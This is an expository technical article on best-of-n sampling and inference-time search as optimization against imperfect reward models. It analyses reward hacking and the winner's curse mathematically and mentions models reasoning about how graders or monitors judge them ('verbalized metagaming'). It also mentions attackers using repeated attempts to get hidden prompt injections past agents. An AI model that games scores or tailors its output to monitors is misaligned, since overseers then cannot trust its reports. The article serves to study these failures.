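# Best-of-n sampling and inference-time search as optimization against imperfect scores

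## Sampling many answers and keeping the one that scores best

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without further training. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a second program scores them, and the user receives only the answer with the highest score. For example, if somebody asks a chatbot why sunsets are red, the model might write 100 answers, which differ because it chooses each word partly at random. A separate neural network, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores each one.

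The method is easy to set up and usually helps, but the score is imperfect. The user wants a correct and clear explanation, while the network estimates which explanation a person would have picked, and that estimate is sometimes wrong. A system that samples 100 answers has 100 chances to draw one that the network badly overrates, and it is likely to select that answer because of its inflated score. Other ways of using more computation at inference time (when the model answers a question), from tree search to long chains of reasoning, carry a similar risk.

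### Terms and procedure

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. They call the model that supplies the candidates the reference policy, written π_ref. This model has typically learned from human demonstrations how to respond to instructions.

The proxy score, r̂, is the number the system computes and uses to choose an answer. The true reward, r*, is the quality someone actually wants, which often can't be observed directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this distinction and treats every scorer as imperfect, because good human labels are scarce and goals such as safety are hard to turn into a formula. To study the gap between r̂ and r*, experimenters still need some value for r*,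 so they use problems with known answers, fresh human ratings, or a larger "gold" reward model whose scores they treat as the true reward.

Proxy scores come from several kinds of program. A reward model is a network that gives a response a numerical score, usually after training on records of which of two responses a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard statistical model of such choices. The probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂, given prompt x, is

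σ( r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. A one-point lead corresponds to a probability of about 73% that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the fit to the data. The scores therefore rank answers to the same question but carry little information about whether any of them is good, and the highest-scoring of 100 answers may only be the least bad.

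A verifier checks whether an answer is correct. It may be an ordinary program, such as a test suite or a proof checker, or a model trained to recognise correct solutions. A judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or compare two.

Best-of-n itself takes four lines:

1. Draw n responses y₁, …, yₙ to the prompt x independently from π_ref.
2. Compute the proxy score r̂(x, yᵢ) of each response.
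3. Find the response with the highest score.
4. Return that response and discard the rest.

With n = 1, the procedure is the same as sampling from the reference policy, and a larger n selects more strongly for high scores. Many papers call best-of-n "rejection sampling", though statisticians use that name for a different algorithm.

### Why selection counts as optimization

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide to a goal once people optimize for the measure. It is not obvious that the law should apply to best-of-n sampling, because the model's weights don't change and it writes each answer exactly as it would without a scorer.

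Best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of answers that reach the user, although the model itself writes each answer as often as before. A single draw from the reference policy has a 1% chance of being in the top 1% by proxy score. The highest-scoring of 100 draws is in that top 1% unless all 100 miss it, so the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 draws it exceeds 99%. The user then sees top-scoring answers most of the time, whether they are excellent or exploit a flaw in the scorer.

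Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model against a reward model, optimises the same score by changing the model's weights. In the form that Liu and colleagues present, training maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from π_ref, measured by KL divergence. Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but it can only return answers that π_ref could write, and a simple formula gives how far it can move from π_ref in KL divergence for a given n. Best-of-n also has to generate n answers for every question, whereas reinforcement learning does its extra computation once, during training.

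A scorer can favor an answer simply because it is longer. OpenAI tests its models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against written criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet those criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that length can raise such scores without improving answers in real use. On the version of the test for clinicians, OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. Best-of-100 sampling against the unadjusted score would select partly for length.

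### Parallel, stepwise and serial search

Best-of-n is the simplest form of parallel search. A model makes many complete attempts independently, and the system keeps the one that scores best. Stepwise search selects earlier, by generating several candidates for the next step, scoring the partial solutions, and extending only the promising ones. Beam search, for instance, keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at every step. Serial search puts the extra computation into a single attempt, in which the model reasons at length, abandons one approach for another, or writes a draft and revises it.

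These methods differ in where the score comes from, which affects how Goodhart's law can apply. Parallel search with a reward model or a verifier uses an outside score, while a majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency, uses no scorer at all. The vote returns the answer the model reaches most often, so a mistake wins only if it is more common than any other answer. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes a 2025 post in which Anthropic described experiments with sampling several independent thought processes. Anthropic's options for choosing among them were a majority vote on the final answer, a second copy of Claude that checks the work, and a learned scoring function. The second copy is an intermediate case, because it is separate from the attempt it checks but probably has the same tendencies that produced the error.

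Stepwise search nearly always needs a score for unfinished work. Such scores are hard to get because developers can't run half a program or compare half a proof with an answer key. They usually use a process reward model, a network that scores the intermediate steps of a solution, but they can also prompt the model that writes the solution to rate its own steps.

Serial search often runs without a scorer. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning and says they learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The model then steers the search using whatever it learned in training about which lines of thought earn reward. This can show up in the written reasoning. OpenAI tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how a grader or monitor will treat its output, as well as about the task. Serial search can also use an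 outside score, when the model rewrites a draft in response to failed tests or a judge's criticism.

Working systems mix serial and parallel search. A coding agent searches serially when it edits a program, runs the tests and edits again, and its operator may add parallel search by launching several such runs and choosing one. *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (2026), a developer's review of recent research, describes a different limit on each. In one benchmark study of general-purpose agents, performance peaked after three to seven turns and then fell as old material accumulated in the model's context. Additional parallel runs kept raising the number of tasks that at least one run solved, but the models were not good enough at recognising their own successful runs to benefit.

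### Summaries and web browsing, 2020–2021

Research on human feedback first used best-of-n largely as a measurement tool. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on almost 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and used the models mainly as the target for reinforcement learning. They also wanted to know how far they could optimize a score before the summaries got worse. To vary the amount of optimization without training a new model for each setting, they sampled up to 2,048 summaries and kept the one that scored highest, though they considered this an inefficient way to optimize. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a human-written summary, than when they selected by a reward model.

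A learned score was therefore the better target, but it still departed from human judgment. Labelers had made small edits to summaries to improve them. When those edits shortened the text, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The bias toward length that OpenAI corrects for in HealthBench in 2026 was already present in 2020.

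A year later, the method compared well with reinforcement learning in *WebGPT* (2021), in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues taught GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. They first trained it to imitate human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons of answers. They used the reward model in two ways, for reinforcement learning and to pick the highest-scoring of 4, 16 or 64 sampled answers. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the same baseline 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone. The best-of-64 system also beat the human demonstrators, by 56% to 44%.

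Nakano and colleagues offered several explanations for why best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning. Sixty-four attempts can visit many more websites, and the scorer evaluates what they found with the benefit of hindsight. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning that best-of-n does not. Finally, most of the reward model's training data came from the imitation model and from best-of-n, so the scorer may have been more reliable on that kind of answer than on the kind that reinforcement learning produced. The result therefore shows that best-of-n did better against this particular reward model, but it is weaker evidence that selection generally exploits reward models' errors less than reinforcement learning does.

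They also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more samples. Sampling was an efficient use of compute only up to a point. Efficient combinations ranged from 4 samples with a 760-million-parameter model to 64 samples with a 175-billion-parameter model.

### Where laboratories use it now

Customers can now buy parallel sampling. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists its successor, GPT-6 Astra Pro, for Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. According to OpenRouter, which resells access to models, a typical request in pro mode costs several times as much as the same request to ordinary Astra. "Parallel test-time compute" can mean picking one answer by score, taking a vote, or merging several drafts into one, so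 the term does not establish that a Pro model runs best-of-n.

Google DeepMind also sells a specialised reasoning mode, Deep Think. According to the benchmark table in its *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, the mode scores 84.6% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro with ordinary thinking set high. Deep Think runs on the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gap reflects both a better model and more computation. The comparison is cleaner for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a test of fixing real software bugs. It scored 77.2% in the normal setting and 82.0% with parallel compute, according to Anthropic's own figures as reported in Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*, a vendor's roundup of coding results.

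Benchmark reports often include another figure that resembles a best-of-n score but is more generous, because it counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. The four-attempt figures are what best-of-n would score with a perfect verifier, so no rule for selecting among the same four attempts could do better. This limit depends on coverage, the probability that the reference policy gives to good answers on each task.

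The SRE-Bench figures also show why more samples do not always help. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them. It actually solved 68.7%, so its failures were concentrated on tasks where it had little chance, and a scorer can only select from the answers the model writes.

Attackers can also use best-of-n by sending many malicious prompts and keeping whichever works, with the attack's success as the score. Laboratories now test for this, and OpenAI reports results over a set number of attempts. When the security company Gray Swan hid hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

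A developer can also sample many answers, keep the best and fine-tune the model on them, which trains it to produce similar answers without the selection step. Selected answers can help train the scorer too. In WebGPT, people compared answers to produce the reward model's training data, and some of those answers had already been chosen by best-of-n sampling.

A model's safety results may not carry over when a system samples many of its answers and selects the best-scoring one. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the Pro setting could materially change the risk. This is reasonable for behaviour that doesn't affect which answer is selected. It is less safe for a fault that appears in one answer out of a hundred and happens to score well, because an ordinary test would record the fault as rare,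 while a system that selects by score could show it to users most of the time.

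## How much pressure best-of-n applies, measured in KL divergence

Researchers usually measure the strength of best-of-n selection as the KL divergence of the distribution of returned answers from the reference policy. A short formula gives this divergence for any n, and for long answers the value hardly depends on the model, the prompt or the scorer. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 6 nats, and reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further, as Lambert (2025) notes in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This difference shows that best-of-n is a milder form of optimization only if nats are comparable between the two methods.

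### Density ratios and KL divergence

The density ratio of a response compares its probability after selection with its probability before. If π_n is the distribution of answers that best-of-n returns, the ratio for response y is

w(y) = π_n(y) / π_ref(y).

If the reference policy writes an answer once in 1,000 attempts and best-of-n returns it once in 50, the answer's density ratio is 20. Answers that best-of-n returns less often than the reference policy writes them have ratios below 1.

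KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, taken over the answers that selection returns:

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = average of log w(y), with y drawn from π_n.

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If a model gives two answers equally often and selection shifts them to 90% and 10%, the ratios of new to old probability are 1.8 and 0.2, so the KL is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. A system that answered only from the better-scoring half of the model's responses, with their relative odds unchanged, would be log 2 = 0.69 nats from the reference policy. One that likewise answered only from the top 1% would be log 100 = 4.6 nats from it.

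### The formula and its values

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the derivation replaces each score with its quantile. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. An answer at u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what the model writes. If ties never happen, the quantile of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, since 10% of responses must lie in the bottom 10%, and so on up. Three steps remain:

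1. The highest of n independent draws lies at or below u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n.
2. Differentiating gives the winner's quantile a density of n·u^(n−1). A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the density ratio of a response at quantile u.
3. The KL is therefore the winner's average of log n + (n−1)·log u. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, which leaves KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

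| n | KL from the reference policy (nats) | Win rate on the proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The win rate is the chance that the selected answer scores higher than one fresh draw from the reference policy. It equals n/(n+1), because each of the n+1 answers, including the fresh draw, is equally likely to score highest.

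Neither column depends on how good the scorer is. A scorer that computed an arbitrary number from the spelling of each answer would produce the same KL and the same win rate on its own score as an excellent reward model, without improving the answers. By the formula, WebGPT's best-of-64 answers should have beaten a single draw about 98% of the time on the reward model's score, but people preferred them 68% of the time. Part of that gap may be noise in human judgment rather than error in the reward model.

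### Ties make the true KL smaller

Draws can tie because the scorer gives different answers the same score, or because the model writes the same answer twice. For years, papers on best-of-n treated the formula as exact without mentioning ties. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence.

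Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. With two draws, the true KL is 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. With ten, the true KL is 0.69 and the formula gives 1.40. Beyond ten draws, the true KL barely changes, while the formula's value keeps rising. The better output starts at 50%, so selection can at most double its probability, and the KL can never exceed log 2.

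The same limit applies to any answer that the model already gives often. If ε is the reference policy's probability of the answer that selection returns, the formula is accurate while n·ε is small. Once n·ε is large, the formula overshoots by roughly log(n·ε), which grows without limit as n increases. For an essay-length explanation of why sunsets are red, any exact wording has a tiny probability, so the formula is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues tested prompts with Google's Gemma 9B model and found that on short factual questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true value at about 20 samples.

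They also propose an estimator that uses ε directly, since the probability of an answer can be computed from the language model. The estimator is a weighted average of two values. The first is close to the usual formula and has weight (1−ε)^n, the chance that n draws would all miss the answer. The second is close to log(1/ε), the most that selection could raise the answer's log-probability, and has the remaining weight. The estimate never exceeds the formula. It varies from run to run, so users average it over several runs, and it matched the exact KL closely in most of their tests. They conjecture, but have not proved, that on average it never falls below the true KL. Tens of thousands of random trials were consistent with this.

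In one of their constructed cases, a model has five outputs, and the highest-scoring one has a probability of only 1 in 10,000. As n grows, the KL rises at first, then levels off as best-of-n settles on the best of the four common outputs. It rises again only when n approaches 10,000 and the rare output begins to appear. If that output were an exploit of the scorer, anyone using KL as a warning sign could not have predicted it from the plateau.

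Ties matter most when the score is pass or fail. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive the density ratio with ties included and find that the share of responses tied at the top score caps the KL. If a quarter of a model's programs pass a test suite, the KL from best-of-n can never exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats. Extra samples only raise the chance that the user gets a passing program.

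Beirami and colleagues also compare best-of-n with resampling until a response reaches a fixed score. If a fraction p of the base model's responses reach that score, resampling takes 1/p draws on average, has a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the base model, and beats it in 1 − p/2 of comparisons on the proxy score. For a threshold at the top 1%, this is 100 draws, 4.6 nats and a 99.5% win rate. Best-of-n needs 199 draws to reach the same win rate, but its KL divergence is only 4.3 nats. At equal win rates, resampling therefore takes less computation but diverges further from the base model.

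### No answer becomes more than n times likelier

The density ratio n·u^(n−1) is largest at u = 1, where it equals n. This upper bound also holds when scores tie, and for any rule that picks one of n draws, because the system can return a response only if at least one draw produces it. The chance of that is at most n times the response's original probability.

The cap limits how much selection can magnify a scorer's mistakes. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) assumes that a reward model correctly ranks most pairs of responses drawn from π_ref. Such a scorer can still be badly wrong about rare responses. If 0.1% of a model's answers exploit a flaw and outscore everything else, best-of-100 returns one of them 9.5% of the time, just under the cap of 10%. At n = 1,000 the cap rises to 100%, so it no longer limits anything, and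 best-of-n returns an exploit 63% of the time. If the model writes an exploit only once in a million attempts, best-of-100 returns it less than once in 10,000 times.

A limit on KL alone gives much weaker protection. Best-of-100 is 3.6 nats from the reference policy. Another policy at the same distance could return that one-in-a-million exploit about 31% of the time, if nearly all of its divergence came from making that one answer more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version of this problem for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls slowly as its size grows, some policies reach an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the original model. The paper also measures the tails of existing reward models and finds them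 consistent with light-tailed error, so the result is more a warning about future scorers than a description of current ones.

KL is one of many ways to compare two distributions, and others make best-of-n look like a larger change. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves upper bounds for a family of these measures. The proof starts from random waiting times, where the KL divergence between the longest of n and a single one is exactly log n − (n−1)/n nats, and then treats scores and responses as transformations of those times. Applying the same transformation to two random quantities can merge outcomes, as ties do, but can never increase the divergence between them. The bounds are exact when scores vary continuously and no two responses share a score.

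| Measure | Bound for best-of-n | n = 2 | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | log n − (n−1)/n | 0.19 | 1.84 | 3.62 | 5.91 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.250 | 0.779 | 0.945 | 0.992 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 0.33 | 7.3 | 49 | 499 |
| KL with the two policies swapped | n − 1 − log n | 0.31 | 12.2 | 94 | 992 |

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event, on a scale from 0 to 1. At n = 100 it is 0.945. The event that changes most is the answer coming from the top 4.5% by score, which happens 4.5% of the time without selection and 99% of the time with it. The chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to n because it averages the density ratio, while KL averages its logarithm.

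The swapped KL measures how surprising ordinary answers would be to someone who expected selected ones. It is very large because best-of-n almost never returns mediocre answers. At n = 100, a response with a median score becomes about 10^28 times less likely. This has little effect on the usual KL, which averages only over the answers that selection returns.

### The best policy for a given KL

For any KL budget, one policy achieves the highest possible average proxy score. It multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential function of the score:

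π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(β·r̂(y)).

The number β sets the strength, and researchers call the result the tilted policy. It is the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which real training only approximates. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) shows that this optimum is unique, and that any policy with nearly the same KL and average score must be close to it.

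The tilted policy uses the size of each score, while best-of-n uses only the rank. Tilting therefore boosts the top answer more when its lead is larger, but best-of-n boosts it by the same amount whatever the lead. In Choi and colleagues' formulation, best-of-n tilts by the logarithm of the score's quantile instead of by the score itself. The two policies can therefore agree exactly only for one shape of score distribution. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, identify it as a distribution with a maximum score, below which the density falls off exponentially.

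With few possible outputs, best-of-n can have a much lower average score than the tilted policy at the same KL. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-2 raises the average score from 0.086 to 0.145 at a KL of 0.084 nats. The tilted policy with the same KL reaches 0.174 because it shifts more probability to the rare output with the highest score. In this example, best-of-n gets close to the optimum only when n is about 50.

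With many possible outputs, the gap nearly disappears. In Yang and colleagues' numerical tests with random probabilities and scores over more than 1,000 outputs, the KL between best-of-n and the matching tilted policy stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. They also proved that if n = e^(mδ), where m is the response length in tokens and δ is a fixed KL budget per token, the divergence between the two policies, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

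The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the model chooses each token independently and that the score is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar let each token depend on the ones shortly before it, but they still need the score to be a sum of local terms. A reward model that scores an argument's coherence is not such a sum. The theorem also requires an unrealistic number of samples. A budget of 0.1 nats per token over a 500-token answer would take e^50 samples, or about 5 × 10^21. Because the theorem concerns divergence per token, the total divergence over a long answer need not vanish.

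Mroueh gives a bound for finite n when scores are bounded. One factor in it shrinks as 1/√n, but another grows as the tilt gets stronger. These results help explain why best-of-n does so well in practice, but they don't guarantee that it will for a particular model and scorer.

*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) trains a model to sample molecules directly from a tilted distribution. At its stronger settings, best-of-n from the untilted model gave a better tradeoff between the predicted property and KL than the trained model did, though it required generating n molecules for each one kept. Variants of best-of-n can come even closer to the optimum, including one from Khalaf and colleagues that draws a random number of samples.

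All of this concerns the proxy score. The tilted policy achieves the highest expected proxy score for a given KL divergence partly by favoring answers with exceptionally high scores, which may be the ones the scorer overrates most. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, not the gaps between them, and this could be an advantage when the highest scores are unreliable.

### Why a small KL does not make selection mild

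The KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching a KL of d nats takes about e^(d+1) samples. Five nats need about 400 samples, ten need 60,000 and twenty need 1.3 billion. Each further nat multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7. The pressure on the score also grows slowly. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) finds that best-of-n resembles a tilted policy whose strength grows roughly as √(2 log n), so going from 100 samples to 10,000 makes the tilt only about 1.4 times as strong.

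This limits what anyone can do with best-of-n. But a much larger KL divergence from reinforcement learning than the 6 nats from best-of-1,000 does not by itself show that best-of-n has put far less pressure on the score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested best-of-n and reinforcement learning in the same setting. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimized GPT-3 models against the imitations, using up to 60,000 samples for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain in gold reward, and it also reached a far higher KL divergence before the gold reward started to fall. The same KL divergence can therefore reflect much heavier optimization with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning.

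They suggest this is because best-of-n searches close to the original policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from wherever the last one ended. Without a KL penalty, the KL from reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that movement may be unrelated to the score. For example, if a model used to open 1% of its answers with a certain phrase and training makes it open every answer that way, that change alone adds 4.6 nats, more than best-of-100 does, even if the phrase has no effect on the score.

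Best-of-n raises the average score by nearly as much as its KL allows. Mroueh proves that if scores follow a normal distribution, no policy with a KL of d from the reference policy can raise the average score by more than √(2d) standard deviations. For best-of-100 the limit is 2.69, and the highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 93% of the limit. So best-of-n has a small KL partly because nearly all of its movement goes into raising the score, which doesn't help if the score is wrong. When scores tie, the KL may be even smaller, because any error in the formula overstates it.

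KL is also a poor measure of benefit. Choi and colleagues find that when a proxy is optimized very gently, the first gains in human-rated quality are proportional to the square root of the KL times the correlation between proxy and quality. At the same KL, a scorer with a correlation of 0.6 should initially produce three times the gain of one with a correlation of 0.2. They checked their predictions only up to 0.10 nats, which is less than the KL of best-of-2. They also trained a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its measured gain was about half of what ideal tilting would have achieved at the same KL.

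KL remains useful as a direct measure of how much of the original model's behavior survives. Beirami and colleagues value a low KL as a sign that the model keeps abilities the score does not test. Gao and colleagues consider the proxy score itself as an alternative measure of pressure on the score. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike than they did against KL. Reinforcement learning at first showed a larger gap between proxy and gold, but later reached a higher peak in gold reward. A developer who replaced reinforcement learning with best-of-n and kept the same KL limit would probably be optimizing the score harder than before.

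## Why the top-scoring answer is usually worse than its score suggests

When bidders in an auction have to estimate the value of an item because nobody knows what it is worth, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it. Winners therefore tend to overpay, even when the bidders' estimates are right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Khalaf and colleagues point out that it also occurs in best-of-n sampling. A proxy score is an estimate too, and the highest of many scores is usually too high, even if the answer is also good.

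### An example with normally distributed errors

Suppose the true reward r* of a model's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution, so each answer's score is r̂ = r* + error. The scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average, so the best-of-100 winner has an average score of 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55.

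True reward and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any high score. The winner's true reward is therefore 1.77 on average, and the other 1.77 is error. For normal distributions with mean 0, the general rule is

average r* at score r̂ = r̂ · Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(error)).

| n | Winner's average score | Winner's average true reward | Average true reward with a perfect scorer |
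|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As n grows, the score increasingly overstates the winner's quality, but the winner's true reward keeps rising. A worse scorer slows this rise without reversing it. If the scorer's error had a standard deviation of 2, the winner of best-of-100 would have an average score of 5.61 and an average true reward of 1.12, which is still far better than a random answer.

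In the original example, a developer could remove the overstatement by halving every score, so that the winner's score would equal its true reward on average. But the answers would be no better, because halving the scores leaves their order unchanged and best-of-n would return the same answer. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use the fact that best-of-n depends only on the scores' order to study when true reward can fall.

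Average true reward cannot fall as the score rises if the errors are independent of true reward and have a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upward. Normal, uniform and Laplace (double-exponential) errors all qualify. The result holds for any distribution of true reward. With normal errors, the slope of average true reward against score equals the variance of true reward among answers with that score, divided by the variance of the error, and a ratio of variances can't be negative.

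### What a fall in true reward requires

Gui and colleagues plot the average true reward of answers at each score quantile u, and call this the calibration curve, Q(u). The winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), so the average true reward of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

A larger n puts more weight on the right-hand end of the calibration curve. One more sample changes the result only if it beats the current best, and the effect of adding it depends most on the part of the curve near u = n/(n+1). True reward can therefore fall as n grows only if the curve slopes downward somewhere.

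The part of the curve that matters depends on n. Drawing a second sample helps exactly when true reward and score quantile are positively correlated across all of the model's answers. At n = 64, the selected answer scores in the top 1.1% half the time, and a scorer that ranks ordinary answers well may still rank answers in that range badly. Developers usually judge reward models by the share of pairs they rank correctly, which mostly reflects the middle of the curve.

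### Correct and wrong answers at the top of the ranking

True reward can fall when the scorer makes larger errors on bad answers than on good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes this for questions with checkable answers. If a model is correct with probability p, n samples contain about np correct answers and n(1−p) wrong ones. Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if one of the correct answers outscores every wrong one.

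Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ·√(2 log m), where the first term is fixed and the second grows with m. Whether the top-scoring answer is correct therefore depends on the means when n is small and on the standard deviations when n is large. This gives four phases, depending on which group has the higher mean and which has the larger standard deviation.

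| Average score of correct answers | Spread of correct answers' scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than wrong answers' | Larger than wrong answers' | Rises toward 100% |
| Higher | Smaller | Rises, then falls toward 0% |
| Lower | Larger | Falls, then rises toward 100% |
| Lower | Smaller | Falls toward 0% |

The second row is what Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. To estimate where accuracy turns, they set the two maximum scores equal, ignoring the difference between np and n(1−p):

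μ_c + σ_c·√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w·√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

The result is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.5, n* is about 7. If they differ by 0.2, n* is about 268,000, and hardly anyone would sample enough to see the fall.

For example, suppose that half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Among answers that score 1.8, 69% are correct. That share falls to 50% at 3.5, 37% at 4 and 12% at 5, because the scores of wrong answers vary more. Numerical integration shows that choosing the top-scoring of n answers gives an accuracy of 50% at n = 1, a peak of 65% at n = 5, then 45% at n = 100 and 21% at n = 1,000.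 The formula's estimate of 7 is close to the true peak here, but Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale rather than the exact optimum. They also find that their approximation is off by 3 to 4% on average at 32 samples, so their early-stopping rule, which uses n*, never stops before 32 samples.

Even when the error rate of the top-scoring answer approaches zero as n grows, it can fall slowly. With a perfect verifier, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with n. With a reward model whose scores for correct and incorrect answers have equal spreads and means one standard deviation apart, an approximation implies that going from 100 samples to 10,000 cuts the error rate only by a factor of about 3.5.

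Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for true reward that varies by degree. If errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on true reward, the answers with the highest scores come increasingly from the reward level with the widest spread. If that level is below average, best-of-n does worse than picking an answer at random for large enough n. In one simulation where true reward fell, the scorer still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

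Real scorers may make larger errors on some kinds of bad answer. For instance, a reward model that favors length may give very high scores to answers far longer than those in its training data, even though the extra length no longer helps.

### How often wrong answers have the wider spread

Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in existing data, which had 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They scored the answers with six reward models. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score than wrong answers, but the wrong answers' scores were more spread out. This is the condition for reward hacking if scores are normally distributed.

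However, the scores are often not normally distributed. The paper reports detailed statistics for 18 combinations of a reward model with a set of problems and answers. The scores of wrong answers have the larger variance in 16 of them, but are skewed toward low values in about two-thirds of the 18. Much of the extra variance may therefore come from answers that the scorer rates very badly, which best-of-n would never return.

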